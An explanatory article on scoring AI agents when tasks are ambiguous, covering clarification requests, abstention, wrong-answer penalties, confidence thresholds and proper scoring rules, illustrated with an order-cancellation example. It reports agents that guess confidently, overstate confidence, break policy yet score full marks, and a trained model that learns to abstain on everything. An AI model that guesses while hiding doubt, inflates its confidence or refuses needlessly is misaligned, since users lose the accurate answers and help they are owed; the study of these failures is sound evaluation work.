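# Scoring expressed uncertainty, clarification requests and confident errors in evaluations of AI agents

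## What an agent can do when a task is unclear

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by reading an instruction, calling software tools, reading what they return and choosing the next step. Companies use agents to answer customers, change code, manage files and book travel. To evaluate an agent, researchers run it on a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, and grade each attempt against a result they worked out beforehand.

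Grading an agent is fairly simple when every task has one right result and the agent has everything it needs to reach it. In real use, people often leave out a detail, refer to something that could be either of two things, or ask for something that the rules both allow and forbid. The agent then has to guess, ask, warn or stop, and evaluators need a rule for scoring each choice. The rule also matters outside the test, because developers choose models by their scores and sometimes train models to score higher.

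### The parts of an agent evaluation

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent for customer support. A customer writes, "Please cancel my order." The shop's database holds two open orders in her name, a kettle from Monday and a desk lamp from Thursday. She means the lamp and has forgotten about the kettle.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of tests for conversational agents, lists the parts needed to turn this scene into a test: a domain (here, retail), tools, a database, a policy and a collection of tasks. The agent can look at the shop or change it only through the tools. For example, one tool lists a customer's orders and another cancels an order. The policy contains the shop's rules, such as how late a customer may cancel. The tools and database belong to the environment, a copy of the shop in which a wrong cancellation harms nobody.

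The customer in these tests is usually a program too. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested customer-service agents by having a second language model play the customer, and several later benchmarks do the same. This simulated user writes its messages based on a private instruction, such as "you want to cancel the lamp and keep the kettle", and sees little else besides the conversation. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, the simulated user cannot see the agent's reasoning, its tool calls or the database. The conversation ends when the simulated user emits a stop marker, or after 30 turns or 20 minutes. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), the simulated user has facts that the agent can obtain by asking, but neither can see the expected end result.

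That expected result is the reference answer, the answer or action scored as correct. In the shop example, it is a database in which the lamp order is cancelled and the kettle order still stands. To make the reference answer unique, Yao and colleagues ran an agent on each draft task, read the record, reworded the simulated user's private instruction and tried again until only one outcome was possible. If the instruction had left the payment method open, for instance, the simulated user might have named different cards in different runs. The full task therefore has only one correct outcome, although the agent cannot tell which when it first reads the request.

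An episode is one run of the agent on one task, from the instruction to the agent's last message or action. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, distinguishes the transcript, the complete record of messages and tool calls, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. Evaluators can grade both, and the two may conflict, as when an agent writes that it has booked a flight but the database contains no reservation. A program can check the outcome quickly and with the same result every time, though it may reject a valid solution that its author did not foresee. For free text, evaluators often use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. A model judge can handle varied wording, but its verdicts can change from run to run, and Anthropic recommends comparing them with those of human experts. In the shop, a program can compare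 the two order records with the reference answer, and a model judge can assess whether the agent warned the customer that it was guessing.

### Five responses to one request

Suppose the agent has listed the customer's orders and found both. It can now respond in at least five ways.

| Response | What the customer reads | State of the orders at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| Act silently | "Your order is cancelled." | One order is gone |
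| Act with a hedge | "I cancelled the lamp, which I think is the one you meant." | One order is gone |
| Ask which order | "Do you mean the kettle or the lamp?" | Both orders stand |
| Ask for approval | "Shall I cancel the desk lamp?" | Both orders stand |
| Decline | "You have two open orders and I can't tell which you mean, so I have cancelled neither." | Both orders stand |

If the silent agent picks the kettle, it commits a confident error, which is a wrong action taken without any sign of doubt. The customer will probably discover the mistake when the lamp arrives.

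A hedge is wording that signals doubt while the agent still answers or acts. In a question-and-answer exchange, a hedge can be enough, since the reader may give the answer less weight or look it up. But when an agent acts, it has already changed something by the time the user reads the warning. If a shopping agent cancels the wrong item and the shop then sells its last one, the customer's objection comes too late. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about when agents should refrain from acting, therefore gives no credit for restraint to an agent that takes the critical action and hedges about it.

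They give no credit for a silent halt either. An agent that stops silently leaves both orders in place, which is harmless in itself, but the customer may believe that the lamp is cancelled. Abstention therefore means explicitly deciding not to answer or act, and telling the user. On tasks that require a change to the environment, Liu and colleagues detect abstention with a program that checks the record for the critical tool call and a model judge that reads the final message. Using both also catches an agent that cancels the lamp and then writes that it could not go ahead.

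Asking the customer which order she means is a clarification request, a question about a fact or intention that the agent needs to know. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tasks with unclear or missing details, counts only explicit requests to the user or to whoever controls the agent, so listing the orders again or double-checking what a tool returned does not count. It also counts requests for permission, which *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) treats as a separate response. For example, "Which of the two final_report.pdf files do you mean?" asks for a fact, while "May I permanently delete this file?" asks for approval. The wording of a question matters because it affects what the agent can learn from the answer. If the agent in the shop asks "Shall I cancel the desk lamp?", either answer tells it something about which order the customer means. If it asks "Shall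 I cancel your order?", she will say yes and the agent still won't know which one.

Liu and colleagues count both clarification requests and refusals as forms of abstention, but they affect the customer differently. She can answer a question in one word, while after a refusal she has to work out what to write next. In this episode, asking about the two orders looks like the best response, because it takes one short message and she knows the answer.

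### Four sources of ambiguity

An episode is ambiguous when the available information does not settle what the agent should do. The shop can produce an ambiguous episode in four ways.

Information may be missing. The customer names the lamp but wants the refund "on my new card", and neither the request nor the shop's database contains the new card's number. *HIL-Bench* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which coding agents can ask a simulated human for help, gives the example of a request to count "quick" pit stops in a racing database when nobody has defined how many seconds count as quick.

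The instruction may have several defensible readings, meaning ones that a competent person could justify from its text, as when a customer with two open orders says "my order". The line between ambiguity and missing information is not sharp, and authors draw it in different places. Pochampally files the question about the two reports under missing facts. Huang and colleagues call a task ambiguous when its wording supports more than one reasonable interpretation, and speak of missingness when a key requirement is absent. One practical difference is the number of candidates, since a guess between two orders has an even chance of being right and a guess at an unknown card number has almost none. Huang and colleagues also sort gaps by whether they concern the goal, the context or the constraints. A gap in the goal would leave it open whether the customer wants to cancel the lamp or exchange it.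 A gap in the context concerns which order she means, and a gap in the constraints might concern whether the agent is allowed to waive a cancellation fee.

Instructions or rules can contradict each other. For example, one shop rule may require the agent to cancel any order that has not shipped, while another forbids cancelling any order paid for with a gift card. If the customer paid for the lamp with a gift card and it has not shipped, her request is clear, but the agent has no rule for deciding which of the two takes precedence. Trinh and colleagues describe the same pattern in software work, where one line of a specification favours keeping certain data in a web link and another favours removing them.

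Evidence can be missing or in conflict even when the request and the rules are clear. For example, the customer wants to cancel the lamp order if it has not shipped, but the warehouse record lists the lamp as on the shelf while the carrier's tracking page lists it as on a van. Or the tracking page returns an error, and the agent learns nothing from it. Liu and colleagues use a task with conflicting evidence, in which an agent has to confirm which version of a policy document was approved when the file's metadata points to 2024 and the official registry points to 2025.

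These sources of uncertainty differ in who can resolve them. The customer can supply a card number or name an order, but a manager has to decide which shop rule takes precedence, and nobody in the conversation knows where the parcel is. Asking the user for clarification is therefore the natural response to the first two sources and may be useless for the others. *Position* (2025), a position paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, addresses the uncertainty that users can resolve. It distinguishes uncertainty about which task the user has in mind from uncertainty due to missing input, and recommends that agents reduce both by asking follow-up questions. It also recommends that agents express any remaining uncertainty in their answers, in words that convey more than a bare probability.

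### Ambiguity is not difficulty

A task can be hard without being ambiguous. Suppose the customer asks the agent to cancel "the lamp I sent to my sister", and she has sixty open orders, nine of them for lamps, going to five addresses. The agent may need dozens of look-ups to match the sister's name with an address and the address with an order, but only one order fits. Asking the customer which lamp she means would give her work that the agent could do itself.

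*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga et al., 2025) formalizes the distinction. Let H be the set of all solutions that meet the stated requirements, and H* the set of solutions that are acceptable. A task is ambiguous if H contains all of H* and at least one other solution. For the original request, H contains cancelling the kettle and cancelling the lamp, while H* contains only cancelling the lamp. When the customer answers "the lamp", she adds a requirement that shrinks H to H*. For the sister's lamp, H and H* are the same from the start, however long the search takes.

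This definition of ambiguity does not depend on the model. Kobalczyk and colleagues distinguish ambiguity from model uncertainty, which they measure by how much a model's solutions vary. A model may give varied answers to a clear problem because the problem is too hard for it. Conversely, a model that habitually cancels the newest order will give the same answer every time, even if the request does not say which order to cancel. Evaluators therefore cannot identify ambiguous tasks just by looking for those on which a model's answers vary.

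The definition needs some care with agents, because an agent can look things up. If the kettle had arrived on Wednesday, the lamp would be the only order left to cancel, and the agent could learn this from the order list. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark that removes details from long tasks, classes gaps like this, which an agent can fill by inference, as benign. Trinh and colleagues pick tasks that top models solve about 85 percent of the time within three attempts when they have all the information, so a failure after some of it is removed probably comes from the gap rather than the task's difficulty.

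### The lucky guess

In τ-bench, an episode earns 1 if the final database is identical to the reference and the agent's messages contain the information the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. In the shop example, an agent that asks which order to cancel, is told "the lamp" and cancels it gets the same mark as an agent that guesses the lamp and cancels it at once, because the final databases are identical. Trinh and colleagues criticize benchmarks that reward only correct execution because an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores the same as one that asks. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their own benchmark, where an agent can break the policy by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still receive full marks.

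Repeating a task exposes only some guessing. An agent that picks one of the two orders at random succeeds half the time. Its expected score is 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5 percent, under pass@3, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of three attempts. Yao and colleagues propose a stricter measure that requires success in every attempt, which lowers the expected score to 12.5 percent for three attempts. But an agent that always cancels the newest order passes every time if that is always the order the customer wants to cancel.

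Asking can even score lower than guessing. Huang and colleagues left clarification requests unanswered during their runs. They note that waiting for a necessary answer can be appropriate even though the task stays incomplete. A grader who looked only at the final state of such a run would give 0 to the agent that asked and an average of 1/2 to the random guesser.

Evaluators have two main remedies. The first is to grade more than the end state. *CRM-Agent-Bench* checks for required actions, their order and forbidden changes, and Huang and colleagues fail a run in which the agent read a prohibited source of credentials, even if its final result is correct. Anthropic warns against taking this too far, since agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not anticipate. In the shop example, a grader who required the agent to ask a question would wrongly fail one that found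 the answer in an earlier message from the customer. The second remedy is to make guessing very unlikely to succeed. Trinh and colleagues leave out a detail only if it has too many possible values to guess, such as an exact colour code, and they discard a task if models pass it more than 5 percent of the time without being able to ask. The request with two orders would not qualify, because the agent has only two options to guess between.

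Neither remedy deals with an agent that asks too much. If evaluators test only customers with two orders, an agent that asks every customer the same question gets full marks, even though it would needlessly question customers with a single order. A useful score has to register over-asking (asking when the agent should have proceeded), under-asking (proceeding when it should have asked) and needless refusals. Deducting marks for wrong actions discourages rash guesses but not unnecessary questions. Anthropic advises including both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not.

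Liu and colleagues do this with pairs of tasks, and an agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks in a pair correctly. In the shop, one customer would have a single open order and the other would have two. An agent that always cancels fails with the second customer, and one that always asks fails with the first, so both score zero. An agent that ignores the database and chooses at random, cancelling with probability p and asking otherwise, passes both with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. This scoring still counts the two mistakes equally, but a shopkeeper would consider a wrong cancellation worse, since the customer may lose the lamp, while a needless question takes her a few seconds to answer.

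## Scoring a wrong answer below "I don't know"

A shopkeeper who considers a wrong cancellation worse than a needless question needs a score that ranks them the same way. One such score subtracts points for wrong actions and gives zero for abstentions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues for grading language models this way. It attributes hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods that a model presents as fact, partly to how benchmarks award points. The paper is about models that answer questions, but much of its reasoning also applies to an agent that has to choose between acting and holding back.

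### Why accuracy rewards guessing

The argument starts from the usual grading rule, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Suppose a model's best guess has probability p of being right. Guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above 0.

Kalai and colleagues prove a general version. They consider a test-taker who knows the grading rule but not the correct answer, and who may hold any beliefs about what that answer is. They assume that each question has a finite list of plausible responses, that at least one response other than an abstention is correct, and that every abstention scores 0. The test-taker must then give some answer a positive probability of being correct, so that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. The proof doesn't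 depend on how the model works, so it also covers a model that can search the web. If the search is inconclusive, guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Abstentions do not score 0 on every benchmark. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the paper, mentions a social bias benchmark in which "I don't know" is often the listed answer. One of its questions describes a Christian and a Muslim running from an explosion and asks who probably planted the bomb. The designer of an agent benchmark can score an ambiguous episode in a similar way. If the reference answer for the customer with two open orders is to ask which order she means, a guess earns nothing and the argument no longer applies.

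Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give an abstention no credit, which rewards guessing. Eight of the ten came from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. In SWE-bench, for example, a broken patch and an honest report that the model could not find the fault both count as failures.

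The exception is WildBench, where a model judge scores replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Even there, the instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors. An admission of ignorance may therefore score below a partly false answer. Ten benchmarks is a small sample, but Kalai and colleagues chose them for their influence, which suits the argument because developers pay most attention to the most widely reported benchmarks.

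The argument also depends on developers acting on the scores. Kalai and colleagues say developers do this when they choose training data, model designs and algorithms. In the 2026 paper, they show how this could discourage a useful fix. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. The fix had each model answer every question twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. It reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, from 49 to 42 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 36 percent for Grok 4. When the researchers subtracted a point for each wrong answer, the fix raised all four scores, GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28 points per question. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had a reason to drop the fix. The experiment shows that the incentive exists but does not measure how often developers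 act on it.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work for general readers, argues that the problem will not fade as models learn more, because some real questions have no available answer and accuracy will therefore never reach 100 percent. The request from the customer with two orders is an example. Kalai and colleagues conclude that benchmark designers should change the scoring of the tests that developers already use. Adding a few special tests for hallucination would not be enough, because a model that admits uncertainty would still score worse on all the others.

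### The penalty and the threshold

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention, and subtracts L points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect p − L(1 − p) points from answering. Answering is worthwhile if this is more than 0:

p − L(1 − p) > 0, which means p > L/(1 + L).

The fraction L/(1 + L) is the confidence threshold t. Under the scoring rule, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above t. A grader who wants a particular threshold can solve for L to get L = t/(1 − t), the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose. The table gives the expected score for answers with three different chances of being right.

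| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if p = 0.6 | Expected score if p = 0.8 | Expected score if p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The 2025 paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds, and the 2026 version gives the correct value for 0.75, which is 3.

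A grader can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and t for an abstention. Answering has an expected score of p, so the model should again answer only if p is greater than t. Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty rule, with 1 for a correct answer, −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer and 0 for an abstention. Kalai and colleagues used the reward version in their 2026 experiment because it is easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75 percent of the credit, a guess has to be more than 75 percent likely to be right.

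The mathematics goes back at least to 1970, when C. K. Chow published *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. Chow studied recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it. His optimal rule accepts a classification only when its probability of being correct exceeds a threshold, which depends on how heavily errors and rejections are penalized. Several Indian entrance exams also penalize wrong answers by deducting marks, as the American SAT used to.

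For language models, Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the scoring rule. They suggest an instruction such as "answer only if you are more than 75 percent confident", followed by the points for each outcome. They call a question with such an instruction an open rubric. Students guess less when they know that wrong answers lose marks, and the hope is that models will do the same. If the penalty is hidden, a model can't tell whether it is taking an exam that rewards guesses or advising someone who would be harmed by one.

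In the shop, p is the probability that the agent picks the order the customer means. With two equally likely orders, p is 0.5. A penalty of 1 makes guessing and abstaining equally good, and under a penalty of 3 the agent loses a point on average each time it guesses. The rule therefore discourages the silent cancellation, but it gives the same score of 0 for declining and for asking the customer which order she means. Kalai and colleagues recognize that models can signal doubt by hedging or asking questions, but leave those responses out of the calculation. Weighing the value of the customer's reply against the trouble of asking her requires a separate calculation.

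### Two agents on 100 questions

Suppose two agents take a 100-question test. Agent A answers every question and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Agent B gets 57 right and 3 wrong, and abstains on the other 40. With a penalty of L for each wrong answer, agent A scores 70 − 30L and agent B scores 57 − 3L.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Agent A | Agent B | An agent that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
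| 0 (plain accuracy) | 70 | 57 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 54 | 0 |
| 3 | −20 | 48 | 0 |
| 9 | −200 | 30 | 0 |

Agent A leads by 13 points on accuracy, but agent B leads with a penalty of 1. The two scores are equal when 70 − 30L = 57 − 3L, so agent B leads when L is above 13/27, or about 0.48, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.325.

If the two agents give identical answers to the 60 questions that B answers, the threshold equals the accuracy of Agent A's 40 extra answers. Of these, 13 are right and 27 are wrong, which is an accuracy of 32.5 percent. An employer who needs each answer to be at least that likely to be right is better off without those 40 answers.

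Agent B's advantage comes from which questions it skips. If agent A abstained on 40 questions at random, it would get about 42 right and 18 wrong. At a penalty of 1 it would score 24, which is worse than the 40 points it gets by answering everything. Random abstention moves the total closer to zero, so it helps only when the agent's score is negative. A good abstention policy has to pick out the questions that the agent would probably get wrong.

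Real models can differ even more sharply than the two agents. On SimpleQA with no scoring rule in the prompt, Kalai and colleagues measured an accuracy of 16.0 percent for GPT-5-mini and 20.6 percent for the older o4-mini. GPT-5-mini answered 20.8 percent of the questions wrongly and declined to answer 63.2 percent, while o4-mini answered 76.8 percent wrongly and declined only 2.6 percent. A penalty of about 0.08 per wrong answer would be enough to put GPT-5-mini ahead. The researchers then told both models to guess, since an abstention would count as wrong. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8 percent, and o4-mini's was 20.2 percent. The original gap in accuracy therefore came from GPT-5-mini's greater caution and was not evidence that o4-mini knew more.

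### Whether models follow a stated penalty

GPT-5-mini followed the instruction to guess. An open rubric also depends on models abstaining more often as the penalty for wrong answers rises, and the evidence that they do is much weaker.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested 11 leading models on three benchmarks: school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. They told the models that abstaining was allowed, stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, and asked them to maximize their expected score. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99 percent sure. The models typically abstained on less than 1 percent of the questions at every penalty, while their error rates stayed above 10 percent. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers 10 of 100 questions wrong and the rest correctly loses 1,000 points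 and gains only 90. Models designed for long step-by-step reasoning, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, did no better than the rest.

In the 2026 SimpleQA experiment, Kalai and colleagues stated thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and all four models did abstain more often as the threshold rose. But at the two highest thresholds, where the penalties were 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by never answering. The two experiments used different models, questions and instructions, and SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, which leave more room for doubt than school mathematics does. Both experiments used models released in 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may respond differently.

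A model can abstain more often without following the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the number from the effect of the wording around it. The main experiment gave 500 trivia questions to 12 versions of small open models, from three stages in the training of four model families. With the wording of Kalai and colleagues and a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20 percent of the questions on average. When Moon added a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91 percent. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

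Four other models had more room for abstention to rise. They abstained on 38 to 66 percent of the questions with the extra line, and the higher threshold raised their rates by at most 3.4 points, so the high starting rate does not explain the result. The decisions on single questions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should also decline it at 0.9 if its estimate of its chances of being right stays the same. On average across the 12 versions, 13.5 percent of the questions broke this pattern at some pair of thresholds, and in one version 40 percent did.

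Moon also gave the models the probability they would otherwise have to estimate. Each model received one of its own answers, the scoring rule, and a statement such as "the probability that this answer is correct is 80 percent", then had to give the answer or abstain. Moon measured the response on a scale where 1 means switching exactly at the threshold and 0 means ignoring it. The 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, reached 0.46 and 0.31, but changing the threshold hardly affected how often they declined ordinary questions. Using a supplied probability is apparently easier than producing one and acting on it.

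These models are much smaller than the ones companies sell as agents, so Moon's percentages should not be applied to those. The warning about wording still applies to any test of abstention. If an evaluator adds a sentence offering "I abstain" as an option and the abstention rate rises, they cannot tell whether the model is responding to the stakes or repeating a suggested phrase. Running the same questions at several thresholds, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, distinguishes the two.

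### Training a model to abstain, or filtering its answers

Because warnings in the prompt had so little effect, Mohamadi and colleagues moved the penalty into training. They used reinforcement learning, giving the model a reward of 1 for each correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and minus the penalty for a wrong answer. They trained a small model once for each of six penalties, using 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth.

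With no penalty, the trained model hardly ever abstained and got about 15 percent of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, its error rate fell below 2 percent, and it abstained on 5 to 10 percent of the easy puzzles and 60 to 95 percent of the hard ones. The scoring rule is meant to produce this selective caution. At a penalty of 20, the model learned to abstain on everything, the easiest way to avoid a large loss. On harder mathematics problems, a second model's error rate fell from 11.4 to 2.75 percent as the training penalty rose from 0 to 10, and its abstention rate rose to 34 percent.

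Models can learn to abstain, but each of these models learned only one level of caution. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model to adapt to a penalty stated in its prompt. It abstained only slightly more as the penalty rose, and it did not match the models trained with a fixed penalty. Moon's training experiment showed a similar weakness. A model trained at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 answered 31 percent of the questions at 0.5 but only 17 percent at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1 percent, but this rose to more than 90 percent when the prompt asked for a short reply.

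Another approach leaves the model unchanged and filters its answers. The model always answers, a separate step estimates the probability that the answer is right, and an ordinary program releases the answer only if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The program always applies the threshold correctly, so the quality of the result depends on the estimate.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared both approaches on one model, Qwen3-14B. Their scoring rule gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, which is the rule of Kalai and colleagues multiplied by 1 − t. For the simplest filter, they asked the model whether its own answer was true, then used 500 questions with known answers to convert the strength of its "True" into a probability. For a more elaborate filter, which they call a selector, they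 trained a version of the model further on 8,000 graded answers.

On trivia questions, the selector released answers to 30.9 percent of the questions, and 14.5 percent of those answers were wrong. The simple filter released answers to 20.2 percent, and 23.0 percent of them were wrong. Reinforcement learning brought no consistent improvement. But Terven and colleagues trained on only 504 questions in each run, so their result is not strong evidence against the much longer training that Mohamadi and colleagues used.

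A filter adjusted on one set of questions can do badly on another, because estimates that are accurate for the first can be too high for the second. When Terven and colleagues applied the selector to a second set of factual questions without adjusting it, it beat the simple filter but scored below an agent that always abstains. Moon saw the same thing happen with a filter adjusted on one trivia benchmark and moved to another. A shop that adjusted its filter on cancellations would need graded examples of refunds before using it on them. A larger limitation for the shop is that all of these experiments used questions with short answers, so they don't show how well a penalty or a filter would work for an agent that takes dozens of steps and can do damage at any of them.

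### Who chooses the threshold, and what it measures

The choice of t can decide which model wins. In the example with 100 questions, an evaluator could make agent A win by setting the penalty at 0.4, or agent B by setting it at 0.5. Kalai and colleagues agree that the penalty should ideally match the harm an error does in real use, but they consider this impractical for a general benchmark because the harm depends on the task and the user. A wrong expansion of an acronym does little damage, while a wrong figure for the load an elevator can carry may kill someone. They argue that an arbitrary threshold is acceptable if the prompt states it. A model that accurately estimates its chance of being right can adapt to any stated threshold, so one model could come out best at all of them. If the penalty is hidden, models that guess more often win at low penalties and models that abstain more often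 win at high ones, and no imperfect model is best at every penalty.

That reply holds only if models adapt, and the experiments found few signs that they do. The ranking of existing models may well depend on t, so a benchmark should publish scores at several thresholds. The company that deploys an agent can narrow the range of thresholds by using its own gains and losses. If a correct cancellation saves the shop 4 dollars of staff time and a wrong one costs it 12 dollars in refunds and apologies, the penalty is 3 and the threshold is 0.75. A single penalty is too crude for tasks with very different stakes. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their rule treats all errors as equally bad, and an agent benchmark could address this by stating a separate penalty for each task.

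Another objection is that a stated threshold tests how well a model follows instructions, when the evaluator wanted to know how well it judges its own answers. Moon lists what a model needs to comply: the option to abstain, the ability to compare the threshold with a probability of being right, and a usable estimate of that probability. A poor score could come from a failure at any of these points, so the objection is correct about the score taken alone. An evaluator can find the cause by also measuring, for example, the abstention rate at each threshold, the response to a supplied probability, and the accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer. The evaluator can also ask the model to state its confidence, which requires a separate scoring rule.

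Customers do not attach a scoring rule to their requests, and Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use. A retail agent has to work out that cancelling an order is riskier than looking one up. A benchmark can test this by leaving the penalty out of the prompt and setting it according to the real stakes, but its designers then have to defend their estimate of the harm. A stated threshold is more useful for checking whether a company can control its agent's caution by writing a number into the agent's instructions.

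The remaining objection is that an agent could win by never answering. It would score 0 at every penalty and so beat any agent with a negative total. An agent's total is negative whenever the share of its answers that are right is below the threshold t. Agent A, with 70 percent of its answers right, scores below zero at any threshold above 0.7, while agent B, with 95 percent right, does so only above 0.95. All 12 of Moon's main models scored below zero at a threshold of 0.75, as the four leading models did on SimpleQA.

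This ranking can be correct for the person who deploys the agent. If each wrong cancellation really costs nine times what a correct one saves, the shop is better off leaving cancellations to its staff than handing them to agent A. But the ranking doesn't show that the silent agent is any good, and a developer who trains for a high score at a single severe penalty may end up with a silent agent, as Mohamadi and colleagues did at a penalty of 20. Publishing the share of questions answered next to the score makes such an agent easy to spot, as does including a threshold of 0, where silence earns nothing and every correct answer counts. The task pairs of Liu and colleagues would also reveal it.

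## Scoring stated confidence and hedged wording

When the shop's agent cancels an order or holds back, it reveals only whether its confidence was above or below some threshold. If it states a number, such as "I'm 60 percent sure you mean the lamp", the shop can apply its own threshold, and an evaluator can compare the stated numbers with the outcomes over many episodes. But the agent can state a number that differs from its actual confidence, so the scoring rule has to give the best expected score for reporting that confidence accurately.

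### Scores that reward honesty

Suppose an agent states a probability r that its answer is right. A simple scoring rule would give it r points for a right answer and 1 − r for a wrong one. If the agent has a 60 percent chance of being right, its expected score is 0.6r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.4 + 0.2r. This is highest at r = 1, so the agent does best by claiming certainty.

A proper scoring rule is one under which an agent gets its highest expected score by stating the probability it believes. The rule is strictly proper if every other number gives a lower expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score, (r − y)², where lower is better. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected Brier score is

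p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

If an agent states confidence r in an answer that has probability p of being right, its expected Brier penalty is (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The agent can't change the second term, and the first is 0 only when r = p. At p = 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.24 for an honest agent and 0.40 for one that claims certainty. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It gives ln r for a right answer and ln(1 − r) for a wrong one, so the loss from a wrong answer grows without limit as r approaches 1.

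### Calibrated but useless

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of correct answers. Evaluators often measure it with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

In the 100-question example, agent A was right on 57 of the 60 questions that agent B also answered and on 13 of the other 40. The table compares four ways A could state its confidence in those same answers.

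| Confidence that agent A states | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent every time | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 50 percent every time | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 70 percent every time | 0 | 0.21 |
| 95 percent on the 60 questions, 32.5 percent on the 40 | 0 | 0.12 |

The last two versions are both perfectly calibrated, but the third only repeats the base rate, the overall share of right answers. A shop with a threshold of 0.75 would get no answers from the third version and 60 from the fourth, 57 of them right. The Brier score gives the two versions different scores because it also depends on how well the stated numbers distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

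Scoring only how an agent ranks its answers by confidence causes the opposite problem. A common ranking measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, and a score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing. If an agent divided all its stated probabilities by ten, its AUROC would stay the same.

Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, studied 201 episodes of Tau2-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, in which the agent's stated confidence clustered at 90, 95 and 100 percent. Rescaling these numbers to fit the actual success rate changed AUROC by only 0.01 but improved the logarithmic score by 5.67. The forecasts scored far worse than a constant forecast of the base rate before rescaling and only 0.008 better afterwards, so they still gave almost no information about which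 episodes would fail.

### Averaging over every threshold

The Brier score is closely related to the threshold penalty. The derivation starts from the penalty rule in its scaled form, which gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Suppose the agent states r, and a program releases the answer whenever r is above t. The answer then counts at every threshold from 0 to r, and the agent earns 0 at every threshold above r. Averaging over all values of t from 0 to 1 gives

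- for a right answer, ∫₀ʳ (1 − t) dt = r − r²/2
- for a wrong answer, ∫₀ʳ (−t) dt = −r²/2

Both results fit one formula, ½y − ½(y − r)². The agent gets half a point for being right, minus half its Brier score.

An agent that states 90 percent confidence scores 0.495 if it is right and −0.405 if it is wrong. At 60 percent, it scores 0.42 or −0.18. Raising its stated confidence from 60 to 90 percent therefore adds 0.075 for a right answer and subtracts 0.225 for a wrong one, which raises its expected score only if it is right more than 75 percent of the time.

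In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) derived the same formula with all the payoffs doubled and used it to train a small model. They had first tried stating a random threshold in each training prompt, but the threshold barely affected how often the model refused. If the model is asked for its confidence and the threshold is applied afterwards, the model doesn't have to apply the threshold itself.

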